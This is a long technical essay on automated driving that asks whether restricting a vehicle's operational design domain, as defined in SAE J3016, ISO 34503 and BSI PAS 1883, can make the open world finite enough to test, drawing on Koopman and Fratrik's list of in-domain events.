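# Whether restricting the operational design domain makes the open world finite

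## The reply from a restricted domain, and what "finite" could mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, performs the whole task of driving a vehicle. The systems now on public roads work only under stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds up to a limit, and perhaps no snow. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain (ODD). Developers use the ODD to define where the vehicle may drive and what the safety evidence has to cover, and also to answer a general objection to machines that learn to drive from recorded examples.

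The objection is the open-world argument. A training set, however large, holds a finite number of recorded scenes, all of kinds that its collectors met or thought to stage. Public roads keep producing other kinds, such as a trailer shedding a load of paddling pools or a film crew staging a crash. A trained system may handle such a scene well or badly, and no number of tests on the recorded kinds can show which it will do. More data adds kinds of scene but can't show that every kind has been included. The argument is more about proof than performance, since a vehicle might drive well in an open world even though its makers couldn't demonstrate this from a dataset.

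Developers reply that their vehicle has to handle only its ODD, not the whole world. A shuttle that serves one campus by day never drives over a mountain pass at night, so its developers don't need data on mountain passes. *Operational Design Domain*, an introductory article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, summarises this reply in its subtitle, "Narrow frame provides safety".

### The definition and its history

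The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly cited as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent, but it introduces them with "including, but not limited to", so it leaves open which conditions belong in an ODD. Each named condition, with its permitted values, is an ODD attribute, and a feature operates as designed only when every attribute is within its limits. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts from a geo-fenced sea port (a geo-fence is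 a boundary on a digital map) and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on one prescribed route.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is about ten years old. The first J3016, of January 2014, used "driving mode" instead. In September 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) made the ODD a central part of its guidance to manufacturers. In the same month, the 2016 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* adopted ODD as the preferred term for many uses of "driving mode". DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces SAE International's later wording back to the American policy. But the policy took its levels of automation from SAE International, so it is less clear who borrowed from whom.

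The 2018 definition of an operational design domain is nearly the same as the 2021 one. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, reproduces the 2018 version. In July 2026 the published edition was still ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart of the current J3016. DIN, the German standards body, lists a joint ISO and SAE successor as a project that began in August 2023.

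J3016 defines six levels of automation, and the role of the ODD depends on the level. Level 0 has no automation and no ODD. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both, in each case under a driver's supervision. A system at Level 3 or above is an ADS. At Levels 3 and 4, it performs the whole driving task inside its ODD, and makers design it to monitor the ODD's limits and prevent operation beyond them. The definitions of Levels 1 and 2 don't include this monitoring and prevention. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request, while a Level 4 system has to operate without relying on one.

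Level 5 has no ODD restriction, or, in the terms of ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), an unlimited ODD. SAE International takes this to mean that the vehicle can drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, though a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop it. The reply from a restricted domain is therefore available to makers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not to anyone who claims Level 5. The label itself proves little, since SAE International treats a level as a record of the maker's design intention and holds that no complete set of tests could verify it.

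### Four premises

Richard Hawkins of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York breaks the reply into obligations. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to define the limits of the domain and then to show that the vehicle is safe within them, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. The U.S. policy has the same structure. As an argument, the reply needs four premises:

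1. Specification: developers can write down the boundary of the domain.
2. Coverage: data and tests can cover what lies inside it.
3. Detection: the system can detect an exit in time.
4. Response: what the system does after an exit is safe.

A developer would present these, with evidence for each, in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Specifying the ODD starts from what the vehicle can't do. Hawkins traces these limits to perception, as when low sun shines into a camera, and to motion, as when ice lengthens the stopping distance. If the developer leaves out a condition that matters, it may be missing from the whole assurance process, because the same description guides the choice of training data, test environments and simulations. Published lists of attributes help developers avoid omissions, but Hawkins notes that none comes with a guarantee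 of completeness, and that very detailed descriptions can become intractable. He advises starting with a coarse description, adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle, and revising the ODD throughout the system's life.

The operational domain is the set of real conditions that a vehicle can meet, whether or not anyone designed for them. A vehicle exits the ODD when the conditions around it no longer fall within the ODD, either because the vehicle moves (the motorway ends) or because the surroundings change (fog comes down). An ODD monitor compares the actual conditions with the ODD description while the vehicle drives. According to Fraunhofer, handling an exit safely depends on the exit being "reliably detected". This is hard because the weather that causes an exit can also stop the sensors from detecting it. DGITM points out that engineers who assume objects at the border of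 the ODD will be recognised unambiguously are assuming that perception works normally, and that fog, rain or a change in brightness can impair it.

Under SAE International's text, a transient change, such as lane markings that fade for a short stretch, isn't necessarily an ODD exit, because the ADS determines when the change calls for a fallback. This is practical, because a car that can follow the vehicle ahead for a few seconds shouldn't start a fallback at every worn line. But if the boundary lies wherever the system calls for a fallback, the system can never fail to detect it. Testing the detection premise therefore requires a boundary defined by conditions in the world, independently of the system's decision.

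The response usually aims at a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The 2016 edition's definition had only "a condition", without "stable" or "stopped". The vehicle may reach this condition by pulling off the road or by stopping in its lane, which is the riskier option on a motorway. At Level 3 a person may take over instead, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International also accepts that an ADS may operate temporarily outside its ODD during the fallback. The developer of a system with a restricted domain therefore still needs some evidence about conditions outside it. For example, if fog is outside the ODD, somebody still has to show that the vehicle can find the hard shoulder in fog.

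### Four meanings of "finite"

The claim about coverage is that a restricted domain contains only finitely much, so enough data and testing will eventually cover all of it. "Finitely much" can refer to at least four things.

"Finite" can mean that the ODD's list of attributes is finite. Every written ODD is finite in this sense, whether or not its list includes all the conditions that affect safety.

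"Finite" can mean that the domain's attributes have a finite number of combinations. If attribute *i* has *kᵢ* permitted values, there are *k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ* combinations, minus any that can't occur. Ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, and twenty give about 95 trillion. Rainfall and brightness vary continuously, so the count is finite only after the developer divides them into bands. A test at one rainfall level is then evidence about the rest of its band only if the vehicle behaves the same way throughout the band.

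A stronger claim is that the domain contains a finite number of situations. A situation here is what happens on the road over a period of seconds, including who and what is there, how they move, and what they do next. Every situation has a combination of attribute values, and many situations share the same one. The number of combinations is finite, but that does not limit how many situations can share one.

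Situations are also finite, at least as far as the vehicle is concerned, because a camera has finitely many pixels and each pixel has finitely many values. But there are 256 to the power of one million possible greyscale images with one million pixels and 256 shades, a number with more than two million digits. The coverage premise needs a list of *kinds* of situation that is short enough to test, known to be complete, and drawn so that success on a few members of a kind is good evidence about the others, and counting pixels doesn't provide such a list.

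Finally, a developer can give up the list and claim a statistical bound on the risk from situations never seen. If a vehicle completes *n* independent trips under unchanged conditions without an injury, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of injury is about 3/*n*. Ten thousand such trips support a claim of fewer than about three injuries per ten thousand trips, and a claim of fewer than one in a million needs about three million trips. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is *N₁*/*n*, where *n* is now the number of events a fleet has logged and *N₁* is the number of those events whose kind occurred exactly once.

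Restricting the domain helps bound risk. Driving the same streets at the same hours produces more repetition, so each mile of testing provides more information about the next. But the estimates assume that future events come from the same distribution as those in the log, and a new school on the route can break that assumption. A low chance of novelty also doesn't limit the harm when something new happens.

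### A shuttle on one route

According to ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for the car industry, the ODD of a low-speed shuttle may consist of predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists on them. A developer might fix the route as a two-kilometre loop through a town and add five attributes: light (day or dusk), rain (none or light), road surface (dry or wet), traffic (low, medium or high) and pedestrians (few or many). This gives a finite list of at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, and a test team could drive them all.

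Many different situations can occur under one combination of attribute values, such as a dry road by day, without rain, in low traffic and with few pedestrians. A child might run out from behind a parked van after a ball. A cyclist might carry a ladder whose end swings across the lane. A police officer might wave the shuttle onto the wrong side of the road, or two removal men might put a wardrobe down in front of the shuttle. None of these events changes an attribute's value, so they all happen inside the ODD, and a perfect ODD monitor would register no exit. The attribute list and the combinations are finite, but nobody has a complete list of the situations.

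SAE International's own examples contain the same gap. In one, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks *within its ODD*, can't get past them, and needs a new path from a remote human. In another, the vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant identifies it as an empty bag. Both vehicles at least stop and get help. The reply, as the four premises state it, doesn't cover a vehicle that meets something new inside its domain and drives on. The U.S. Department of Transportation tried to close the gap through foresight. In its policy, it lists 28 sample competencies, including following a police officer's signals, and expects manufacturers to address further events that "reasonably could be anticipated" in the given ODD. That is a sensible expectation, but it doesn't make the set of events finite.

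The reply plainly works in some domains. Driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses with physical barriers that keep everyone else out. SAE International cites them as Level 4 systems with a very simple ODD, and contrasts them with Level 3 systems on open roads, which face a much harder task despite their lower level. The barrier is what makes the people mover's world manageable. A developer can also write "fixed route" in an ODD description for a public street, but without a barrier, other people and vehicles can still enter the route.

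The developer of the town shuttle can try to get the effect of a barrier by excluding more scenes from the domain, such as police directing traffic or furniture in the road. The system no longer has to handle those scenes, but it has to detect them as exits from the domain. At the limit, the developer excludes everything that isn't on the list of tested kinds. By definition, nothing new can then happen inside the domain, but the system still meets the open world at the boundary, where its monitor has to recognise that a scene is unlike anything on record. Machine-learning researchers call a version of this task out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

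DGITM considered and rejected a related move, which it calls the "pure" definition, under which the ODD would be the full set of hazard scenarios that the system can handle without unacceptable damage. Writing such an ODD would first require a detailed analysis of the scenarios. The car would also be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and the driver could not predict when it would hand back control. DGITM therefore keeps hazards and responses out of the ODD description and assigns them to scenario-based testing. This makes the description easier to write, but whether the coverage premise holds then depends on the scenarios.

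### Where the evidence lies

The four premises have to be tested against different evidence. For specification, the evidence is the attribute lists in the British standard BSI PAS 1883 and in ISO 34503. For coverage, it is Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik's list of what can happen inside a domain. UN Regulation 157, which allows automated driving in motorway traffic jams, provides evidence on coverage in a deliberately narrow domain and on the handover to a driver at its edge.

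Three of the cases mainly concern detection: Gyllenhammar's four strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its domain, experiments with runtime monitors on aircraft that land by camera, and theorems on whether a machine can learn out-of-distribution detection. Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust tests detection in the field, while a human driver provides the response. Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads, closed ramps and dark junctions test coverage, detection and response without a human driver. UN Regulation 185 requires a safety case for an ADS, so it tests whether a bound on risk can replace a complete list of situations, which no developer has.

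## The ODD taxonomies of BSI PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

The specification premise is that developers can write down the boundary of the domain. PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, and ISO 34503, from the international body ISO, give them a vocabulary for doing so. Each document contains a taxonomy, a tree of named conditions. To describe the ODD of a particular vehicle, a developer picks conditions from the tree and sets limits for them.

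PAS 1883 came before ISO 34503. Khastgir (2020) set it out for BSI in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, with a steering group that included the Met Office, a county council, an insurer and developers of self-driving software. BSI (2020) announced it as the first taxonomy for specifying an ODD. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which BSI can produce quickly to meet an industry need. It doesn't have the status of a British Standard.

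BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March 2025, according to its catalogue entry, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The replacement, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain* (2025), is a 32-page guide to ISO 34503. The 2020 text had informed the ISO standard. For the new edition, BSI removed the material that the ISO standard had superseded, added examples and explained the grammar of ODD statements further. According to the scope of the consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide also extends ISO's taxonomy with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

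### What the trees contain

Both documents divide the world into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery stays in one place. Environmental conditions are the weather, the air, the light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements move, and they include the automated vehicle. ISO 34503 counts a traffic light or a lifting bridge as scenery because it changes state but stays in place. The table shows a selection from the ISO taxonomy.

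| Branch | Attribute | Examples of values or measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | Zone | geo-fenced area, school zone, port, interference zone (tall buildings, overhead wires, dense foliage) |
| Scenery | Drivable area type | motorway, distributor road, minor road, slip road, shared space |
| Scenery | Drivable area geometry | radius of a curve, up-slope, down-slope, level |
| Scenery | Lane marking | clear, blurred, temporary, none |
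| Scenery | Drivable area edge | line markers, paved or gravel shoulder, grass, snowbanks |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | millimetres per hour, with light rain below 2.5 |
| Environmental conditions | Other conditions | air temperature, wind, snowfall, particulates, illumination, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents | pedestrians, cyclists and other road users |
| Dynamic elements | Subject vehicle | its own maximum speed |

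Thresholds make terms like "light rain" testable. Under ISO 34503, whoever specifies an ODD must supply an objective measurement for every attribute. The manufacturer sets the boundary and may attach a duration to it, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Limits can also depend on one another. Khastgir gives the example of a top speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain. ISO reuses the same two numbers in kilometres per hour, so they should not be read as engineering limits.

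A developer may stop at any level of the tree, but under both documents an ODD that names a parent attribute includes all the predefined attributes below it, even if the text never mentions them. If the text lists only "rainfall", the system must handle a cloudburst. Similarly, under ISO 34503, everything inside a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the text explicitly excludes it. A short ODD is therefore often a broad one. For example, "within this geo-fence", read literally, includes every kind of road, weather and road user found inside the fence.

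### A small ODD

ISO's definition format turns attributes into statements that include a condition, exclude it, or make one condition depend on another. For the town shuttle on its two-kilometre loop, an illustrative ODD in this style might read:

- Mode: restrictive. Anything that these statements do not include is outside the ODD.
- Included scenery: the geo-fenced loop; minor roads and shared space; clear or blurred lane markings.
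- Excluded scenery: temporary lane markings and temporary road structures.
- Included environmental conditions: daylight; no rain, or light rain below 2.5 mm/h.
- Excluded environmental conditions: snowfall.
- Included dynamic elements: cars, cyclists and pedestrians; shuttle speed up to 25 km/h.
- Condition: in any rain, shuttle speed up to 15 km/h.

An engineer can use this text to tell whether many conditions are within the shuttle's ODD without knowing anything about its software. Rain at 4 mm/h puts the shuttle outside its ODD, as do temporary yellow lines at a roadworks site. So does driving at 20 km/h in drizzle, although the speed and the drizzle are each acceptable alone.

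It also contains a conflict. If the town lends the loop to a horse-drawn carriage for a weekend, the first statement puts the carriage outside the ODD because no statement includes it, but the zone rule puts it inside because it is within the geo-fence and no statement explicitly excludes it. Perhaps declaring a restrictive mode counts as an explicit exclusion of everything else, but the ODD should state this.

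### Conditions that the text leaves out

A default rule determines what happens to conditions that an ODD doesn't mention. ISO 34503 has a clause on the "type of definition mode" and lets developers leave out attributes irrelevant to their vehicle, "depending on the format definition". This implies that an omission doesn't mean the same thing in every ODD.

ASAM describes the two possible defaults in its concept paper for OpenODD, a proposed machine-readable language for ODDs. In permissive mode, an ODD allows everything its text doesn't exclude, while in restrictive mode it allows only what its text includes. A blank ODD, which refers to a list of attributes but contains no statements, therefore allows every attribute on the list in permissive mode and none in restrictive mode.

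ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall default and leaves permissive mode available for wide domains. Its reason, taken from MUSICC, a project to build a shared catalogue of driving scenarios, is that the real world may contain conditions that nobody put in the underlying list. Under a restrictive definition, these conditions are clearly outside the ODD. This fits SAE International's definition, since nobody can design a system specifically for a feature they didn't foresee. Under a permissive definition, it's unclear whether the system is meant to handle them.

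The default determines whether the domain is closed as written. A permissive ODD includes everything except listed exceptions, so a new kind of thing on the road is inside the domain until someone adds an exception, and the open-world argument applies in full. A restrictive ODD excludes anything it does not list, including things nobody has thought of yet. A developer who answers the open-world argument by pointing to the ODD is therefore relying on a restrictive default, whether or not the document states one.

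The restrictive default is hard to apply literally, however, because every real street contains things that no taxonomy names. The loop might have a skip full of plasterboard, a dog asleep by a gate, or a child's balloon in a hedge. If any unlisted thing put the shuttle outside its ODD, the shuttle would hardly ever be inside it. In practice the developer must mean that unlisted things are outside the ODD only if they matter to safety. Applying that rule requires knowing which unlisted things matter, and the open-world argument is that nobody can know this in advance.

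The default also doesn't cover behaviour, which ISO assigns to scenarios and not to the ODD. The small ODD above includes pedestrians, so the child chasing a ball and the police officer directing traffic stay inside it under either default. The restrictive default does exclude the wardrobe in the lane, on paper. A restrictive ODD can therefore exclude new kinds of object but not new behaviour by familiar road users.

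### Monitoring

Even where the default places something outside the ODD, the vehicle still has to detect it. ISO 34503 doesn't set a standard for this. Its scope states that it "does not cover the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes". PAS 1883:2020 had the same exclusion. The consultation draft for the 2025 guide repeats it, even though the draft's scope includes support for monitoring and operating an ADS.

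Monitoring is mandatory under these documents. Khastgir requires the ADS to monitor itself and the ODD attributes while it drives. ISO calls the comparison between present conditions and the ODD essential for deciding when to stop or hand over, and expects the monitor to forecast an exit with enough time to spare. During trials, a safety operator may do the monitoring instead. The exclusion leaves open how accurately and quickly the system must measure each attribute, and how often it may miss an exit or report a false one.

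The rainfall limit of 2.5 mm/h is objective, but a vehicle may still be unable to use it as a boundary. In two minutes, about 0.08 mm of water falls at 2.5 mm/h and 0.1 mm at 3 mm/h. To know within two minutes that the rain has crossed from one rate to the other, the shuttle has to tell these depths apart or infer the rate from something else, such as camera images or the drops on its windscreen. A weather station can average over an hour, but a shuttle in a shower can't wait that long.

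ISO 34503 does require developers to define attributes so that the ADS can detect whether it is still within them. The rule is sensible, but a developer could satisfy it by leaving out attributes the sensors can't measure. Those attributes then fall under the default. A monitor that checks only the statements in the ODD would miss the wardrobe, even though the restrictive default puts it outside the ODD.

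### Counting combinations

Suppose a developer describes a domain with 12 attributes and 4 permitted values for each. This gives 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. With 10 values for each attribute, there are 10¹², or a trillion. At one test per minute, day and night, testing every combination would take about 32 years in the first case and about 1.9 million years in the second.

With 2 values per attribute, such as "rain" and "no rain", the same streets yield 4,096 combinations. The larger count comes only from dividing rainfall, illumination, curve radius and the other attributes into finer bands. The count therefore depends on how the developer describes the streets, and the developer can make it almost any size.

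No fact about the world determines the right number of bands. ISO's example puts the upper limit of light rain at 2.5 mm/h, while one of ASAM's sample definitions starts heavy rain above 5 mm/h and adds droplet size as an attribute, requiring droplets more than 1 mm across. Finer bands make it more likely that the vehicle behaves similarly throughout each one, but they multiply the number of tests.

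Engineers can test every pair of attribute values instead of every full combination. With 12 attributes there are 66 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, or 1,056 in all. Each test exercises 66 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This saves a lot of testing if failures come from one condition or from two acting together. The number of combinations therefore doesn't by itself refute the coverage premise, though testing pairs can miss a failure that needs low sun, a wet surface and blurred markings at the same moment.

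An unlimited number of situations can share one combination, which remains the more serious problem. Many of the differences are harmless, because a vehicle that stops for a pedestrian at one spot will probably stop for one 10 cm further along. But the combination of a minor road, daylight, no rain, clear markings and pedestrians also covers a person lying in the lane, a marching band, and two people carrying a pane of glass. Dividing rainfall into finer categories would create more combinations but would not separate these scenes from one another.

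### Formal definitions and machine checks

The standards use ordinary English, and they aren't always consistent. ISO writes that the real conditions at the place of deployment will often be a superset of the ODD, but a few sentences later it writes that one can expect the ODD to be a superset of those conditions. The first statement describes the usual situation, while the second reads more like a requirement a system must meet before it operates there. Several groups have tried to remove this kind of ambiguity.

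ASAM's proposed language treats an ODD as something like a database query that searches all possible situations and returns the ones inside the ODD. Each statement has to evaluate to true or false, so a vague condition such as "unsafe in the wet" has to become a definite limit. A program could then check whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD, whether two statements contradict each other, and whether a vehicle is suitable for a place.

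ASAM works through an example of the last check. The conditions expected in a city include dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, but the vehicle can handle only medium traffic without cyclists, in sun or rain. The comparison shows that the vehicle isn't suitable for the city. It also flags a mismatch between the city's traffic speed of up to 60 km/h and the vehicle's top speed of 50 km/h, which doesn't matter because a vehicle can cope with traffic faster than itself. Both numbers are labelled "speed", so the people who write the taxonomy have to specify that one refers to other traffic and the other to the vehicle, since this can't be determined from the numbers.

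ASAM distinguishes the completeness of the ODD description from the completeness of the underlying list of attributes. A program can verify that the description is complete by going through the list and confirming that every attribute is either in or out, which a default rule guarantees. Nobody can verify that the list itself is complete. ASAM cites PAS 1883 for the point that a list of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive, and speaks of completeness only relative to a chosen reference.

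Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, takes a mathematical route. He argues that much of the confusion comes from defining the ODD without first defining the operational domain. If the relevant attributes are *A₁* to *Aₙ*, and *Dᵢ* is the set of values that *Aᵢ* can take, then the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

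OD = *D₁* × *D₂* × … × *Dₙ*

An ODD specification is a finite set of statements about the attributes. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The ODD is the subset of the operational domain for which all the statements are true. On this view, PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 are misnamed as ODD taxonomies, because they classify the conditions of the operational domain. Those conditions are the same for everyone, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes with its sensors and design.

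In Shakeri's formalism, the specification is finite, but the ODD may be an infinite set. Speed is a real number, so even the three-statement example admits infinitely many combinations. This kind of infinity is manageable, because a single statement such as "below 60 km/h" covers all the permitted speeds. When reviewing earlier work, Shakeri also mentions the endless possibilities of traffic situations, which his equation doesn't capture. It represents the presence of a pedestrian as a single true-or-false value, which is true both for one person walking home and for the marching band.

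In Shakeri's definition, an ODD monitor checks the current conditions as the vehicle's sensors measure them. If a camera misses a pedestrian on the motorway, the measured value for a pedestrian being present is "false", and the specification comes out true because the logic is applied correctly to a wrong measurement. Shakeri leaves open how to measure conditions, but he names some of the problems, including measurement error and whether to treat an object as a point or give it a radius. He also adopts a permissive default for attributes that a specification doesn't mention. For example, a vehicle may be unable to measure smoke in the air, but if the specification omits smoke, he assumes that the system may drive in any amount of it.

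*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the restrictive default and has a more practical aim. It encodes ISO 34503 in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The template defines a type and a permitted range for each attribute, and a developer fills it in to produce an ODD. If the developer enters a lane speed limit of 31 where the template's maximum is 30, the program prints an error instead of producing the ODD. It also produces no ODD if the developer doesn't choose between left-hand and right-hand travel, because that attribute has no default value.

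These checks catch typing errors, impossible values and forgotten entries, which is useful in a document that many engineers share. They can't show that 30 was the right ceiling or that the template has all the attributes that matter. The default values also make the restrictive rule less clear. If a developer doesn't mention lane width, the template enters 2.7 metres. A reader of the finished ODD would see that width and might assume somebody had chosen it.

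Skoglund and colleagues also rate traceability between the ODD and the taxonomy as only partly solved, and list dynamic checking during operation among the remaining challenges. Still, they claim that the well-defined parameters of a formal ODD can replace "an infinite range of real-world conditions" and substantially reduce the physical testing needed. They present this as a step towards solving the "billion-mile" problem, which is that a fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to demonstrate its safety by driving alone. The reduction in testing is plausible, since a shuttle with no motorway in its ODD needs no motorway tests. But the parameters replace the range of conditions only in the description. Elsewhere they describe the remaining step more cautiously, as omitting a long tail of improbable situations once the risk they pose is low enough. That is a claim about probability,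 so it needs evidence of how often such situations occur on real roads, which a valid configuration file doesn't supply.

### What the taxonomies are for

Defenders of the taxonomies can fairly reply that none of this is a criticism of the documents. Khastgir presents the ODD as a way to define what a system can and can't do and to tell its users, leading to what he calls "informed safety". In his example, a city council writes an ODD into its procurement specification, while a manufacturer writes one to explain a product's limits and build its safety case. They can compare the two only if "distributor road" and "light rain" mean the same thing in both. He describes the taxonomy as a minimum that users can extend.

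The taxonomy also helps with planning tests, because without a common list a tester might not think of overhead wires or snowbanks at the edge of the road. ISO requires developers to use the ODD as an input when they derive scenarios, and to compare their scenarios with the ODD to find what the tests have missed. Tests should cover operation inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including whether the system can be switched on where it shouldn't be.

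ISO doesn't claim completeness either, and states that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where the vehicle operates. Its remedy is an objective boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves the ODD. A developer who cites conformity with ISO 34503 as proof that the domain is finite therefore claims more than ISO does. The documents support a weaker version of the specification premise, which is that for the conditions somebody has thought to name, developers can write down a boundary that other people can read, dispute and test against.

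In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) carried out a mapping study, a survey that sorts the research literature by topic, and compared the available methods with what standards and industry reports demand. They found that there are few established methods and that some safety engineers don't know how to create a high-quality ODD description or fit ODD work into their processes. They think one description can't serve every engineering use of an ODD because the requirements differ too much. They also see untapped potential in systematic, knowledge-based ways of defining an ODD.

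If each system needs several descriptions, somebody has to keep them consistent, and Hillen and colleagues found a lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD. The default rule makes this harder, because a new edition of a taxonomy can change the meaning of an ODD that nobody has edited. Suppose the new edition adds mobility scooters as an attribute, and an older ODD that refers to the taxonomy doesn't mention them. If the ODD is permissive, it now includes mobility scooters, even if nobody has tested whether the system can handle them. If it is restrictive, it now excludes them, and a shuttle that has shared its route with mobility scooters for years is outside its domain whenever one appears.

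## Koopman and Fratrik's list of what can happen inside a domain

ISO 34503 leaves behaviour out of the ODD and assigns it to scenarios, so somebody still has to decide what the scenarios should contain. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, and Frank Fratrik of Edge Case Research made an early attempt. Their paper, *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019), lists the factors they had found relevant in a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (edited by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019), from a meeting in Honolulu that January.

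Engineers validate ordinary software by tracing each requirement to a test. In a trained system, training data replaces much of the design process, so Koopman and Fratrik start by asking for at least a check that training and testing cover all the relevant operating conditions. U.S. government guidance from 2017 described an ODD by road type, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience, these other constraints were extensive and hard to list for anyone who hadn't already worked on self-driving vehicles.

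### Four groups of factors

The paper has four groups of factors. The table gives a sample from each.

| Group | Sample entries |
| --- | --- |
| ODD | slope and friction of the road; glare; lanes that change direction by time of day; social norms and the signals drivers use to negotiate; how recent the map is |
| Objects and events | a bouncing drink can; a washed-out bridge; a funeral procession; low-flying aircraft; civilians directing traffic; an attempted carjacking; something that fails to move when it should |
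| Manoeuvres | turns, lane changes and parking; driving with nobody aboard; going through a car wash; moving the vehicle to another city |
| Fault management | smashed insects on a sensor; a half-full tanker; stale map data; gaps in the training data; leaving the conditions for which engineers validated the vehicle |

A test case combines entries from all four groups, such as glare, a funeral procession, a left turn and insects on the lens. The developer must either show that the vehicle handles each combination or declare it out of scope. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet will encounter it. Suppose a combination occurs once in a million trips and each vehicle makes 20 trips a day. Ten vehicles would encounter it about once in 14 years. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) reports a fleet of roughly 4,000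 for the robotaxi company Waymo. A fleet of 4,000 would encounter the combination about every 12 days, without any change to the ODD.

The list has 50 bullet points, but a single one can cover many different things. One is "unexpected, incorrect, or exceptional movement" of vehicles, people or other objects. This entry covers every strange movement, but it is too broad for a test team to run as a test. With entries that broad, a one-line list could be complete. Any gaps would be among the entries specific enough to test, such as the drink can.

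Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They add that a vehicle could handle every item correctly and still be unsafe, because factors that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. They also concede that many vehicles won't have to deal with every entry if they can adopt a limited ODD. But when Koopman announced the paper on his blog, he wrote that validation takes "so, so much more than just 'geo-fencing'".

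The paper supports the argument that an ODD restricts conditions but leaves open which objects turn up, what they do, and in what order. A developer could also include objects in the ODD, and the industry group AVSC's ODD lexicon has headings for road users and non-static roadside objects. But, as with the shuttle's ODD, permitting cyclists doesn't determine what a cyclist will do. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), which cites Koopman and Fratrik, describes an ODD together with its detection and response strategies as an attempt to convert an open world into an "axiomatic closed world". The world is then closed only to the extent that the assumptions hold. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it "inherently impossible" to define an ODD that describes every situation the vehicle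 must cope with.

### One kilometre of road

Take a straight, geo-fenced kilometre of minor road, dry and in daylight, with clear markings and a speed limit of 40 km/h. The ODD permits cars, cyclists and pedestrians. All of these could happen there in one year:

- A man stands at the roadside and his dog stands in the lane on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see.
- A student waits at the kerb with a large picture of a stop sign on her backpack.
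- A tow truck pulls a van backwards, so that the van's headlights face the vehicle behind.
- A commuter rides past on an electric unicycle, which makes him look like a standing pedestrian moving at 20 mph.
- Somebody spills cooking oil on the dry asphalt.

Like the events on the shuttle's loop, these leave the ODD's attributes unchanged, with the possible exception of the oil. Koopman and Fratrik list friction as an ODD factor, and a friction limit would exclude the oily patch, though a dry-road requirement alone would not. The developer can add a friction limit after the first skid, but this would not address the dog.

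Koopman describes the real case of the dog in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he recalls nearly driving between a dog and its owner. He slowed down because something about the scene felt risky. Then he saw that the dog was standing only on its hind legs, and worked out that it was straining against a leash he couldn't see. Any reasonable training set includes people and dogs, so the only new thing was how the parts of the scene fitted together. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His conference slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), distinguish new objects, familiar objects with new attributes, and contexts that change the required action. He thinks the contexts are the hardest to collect exhaustively.

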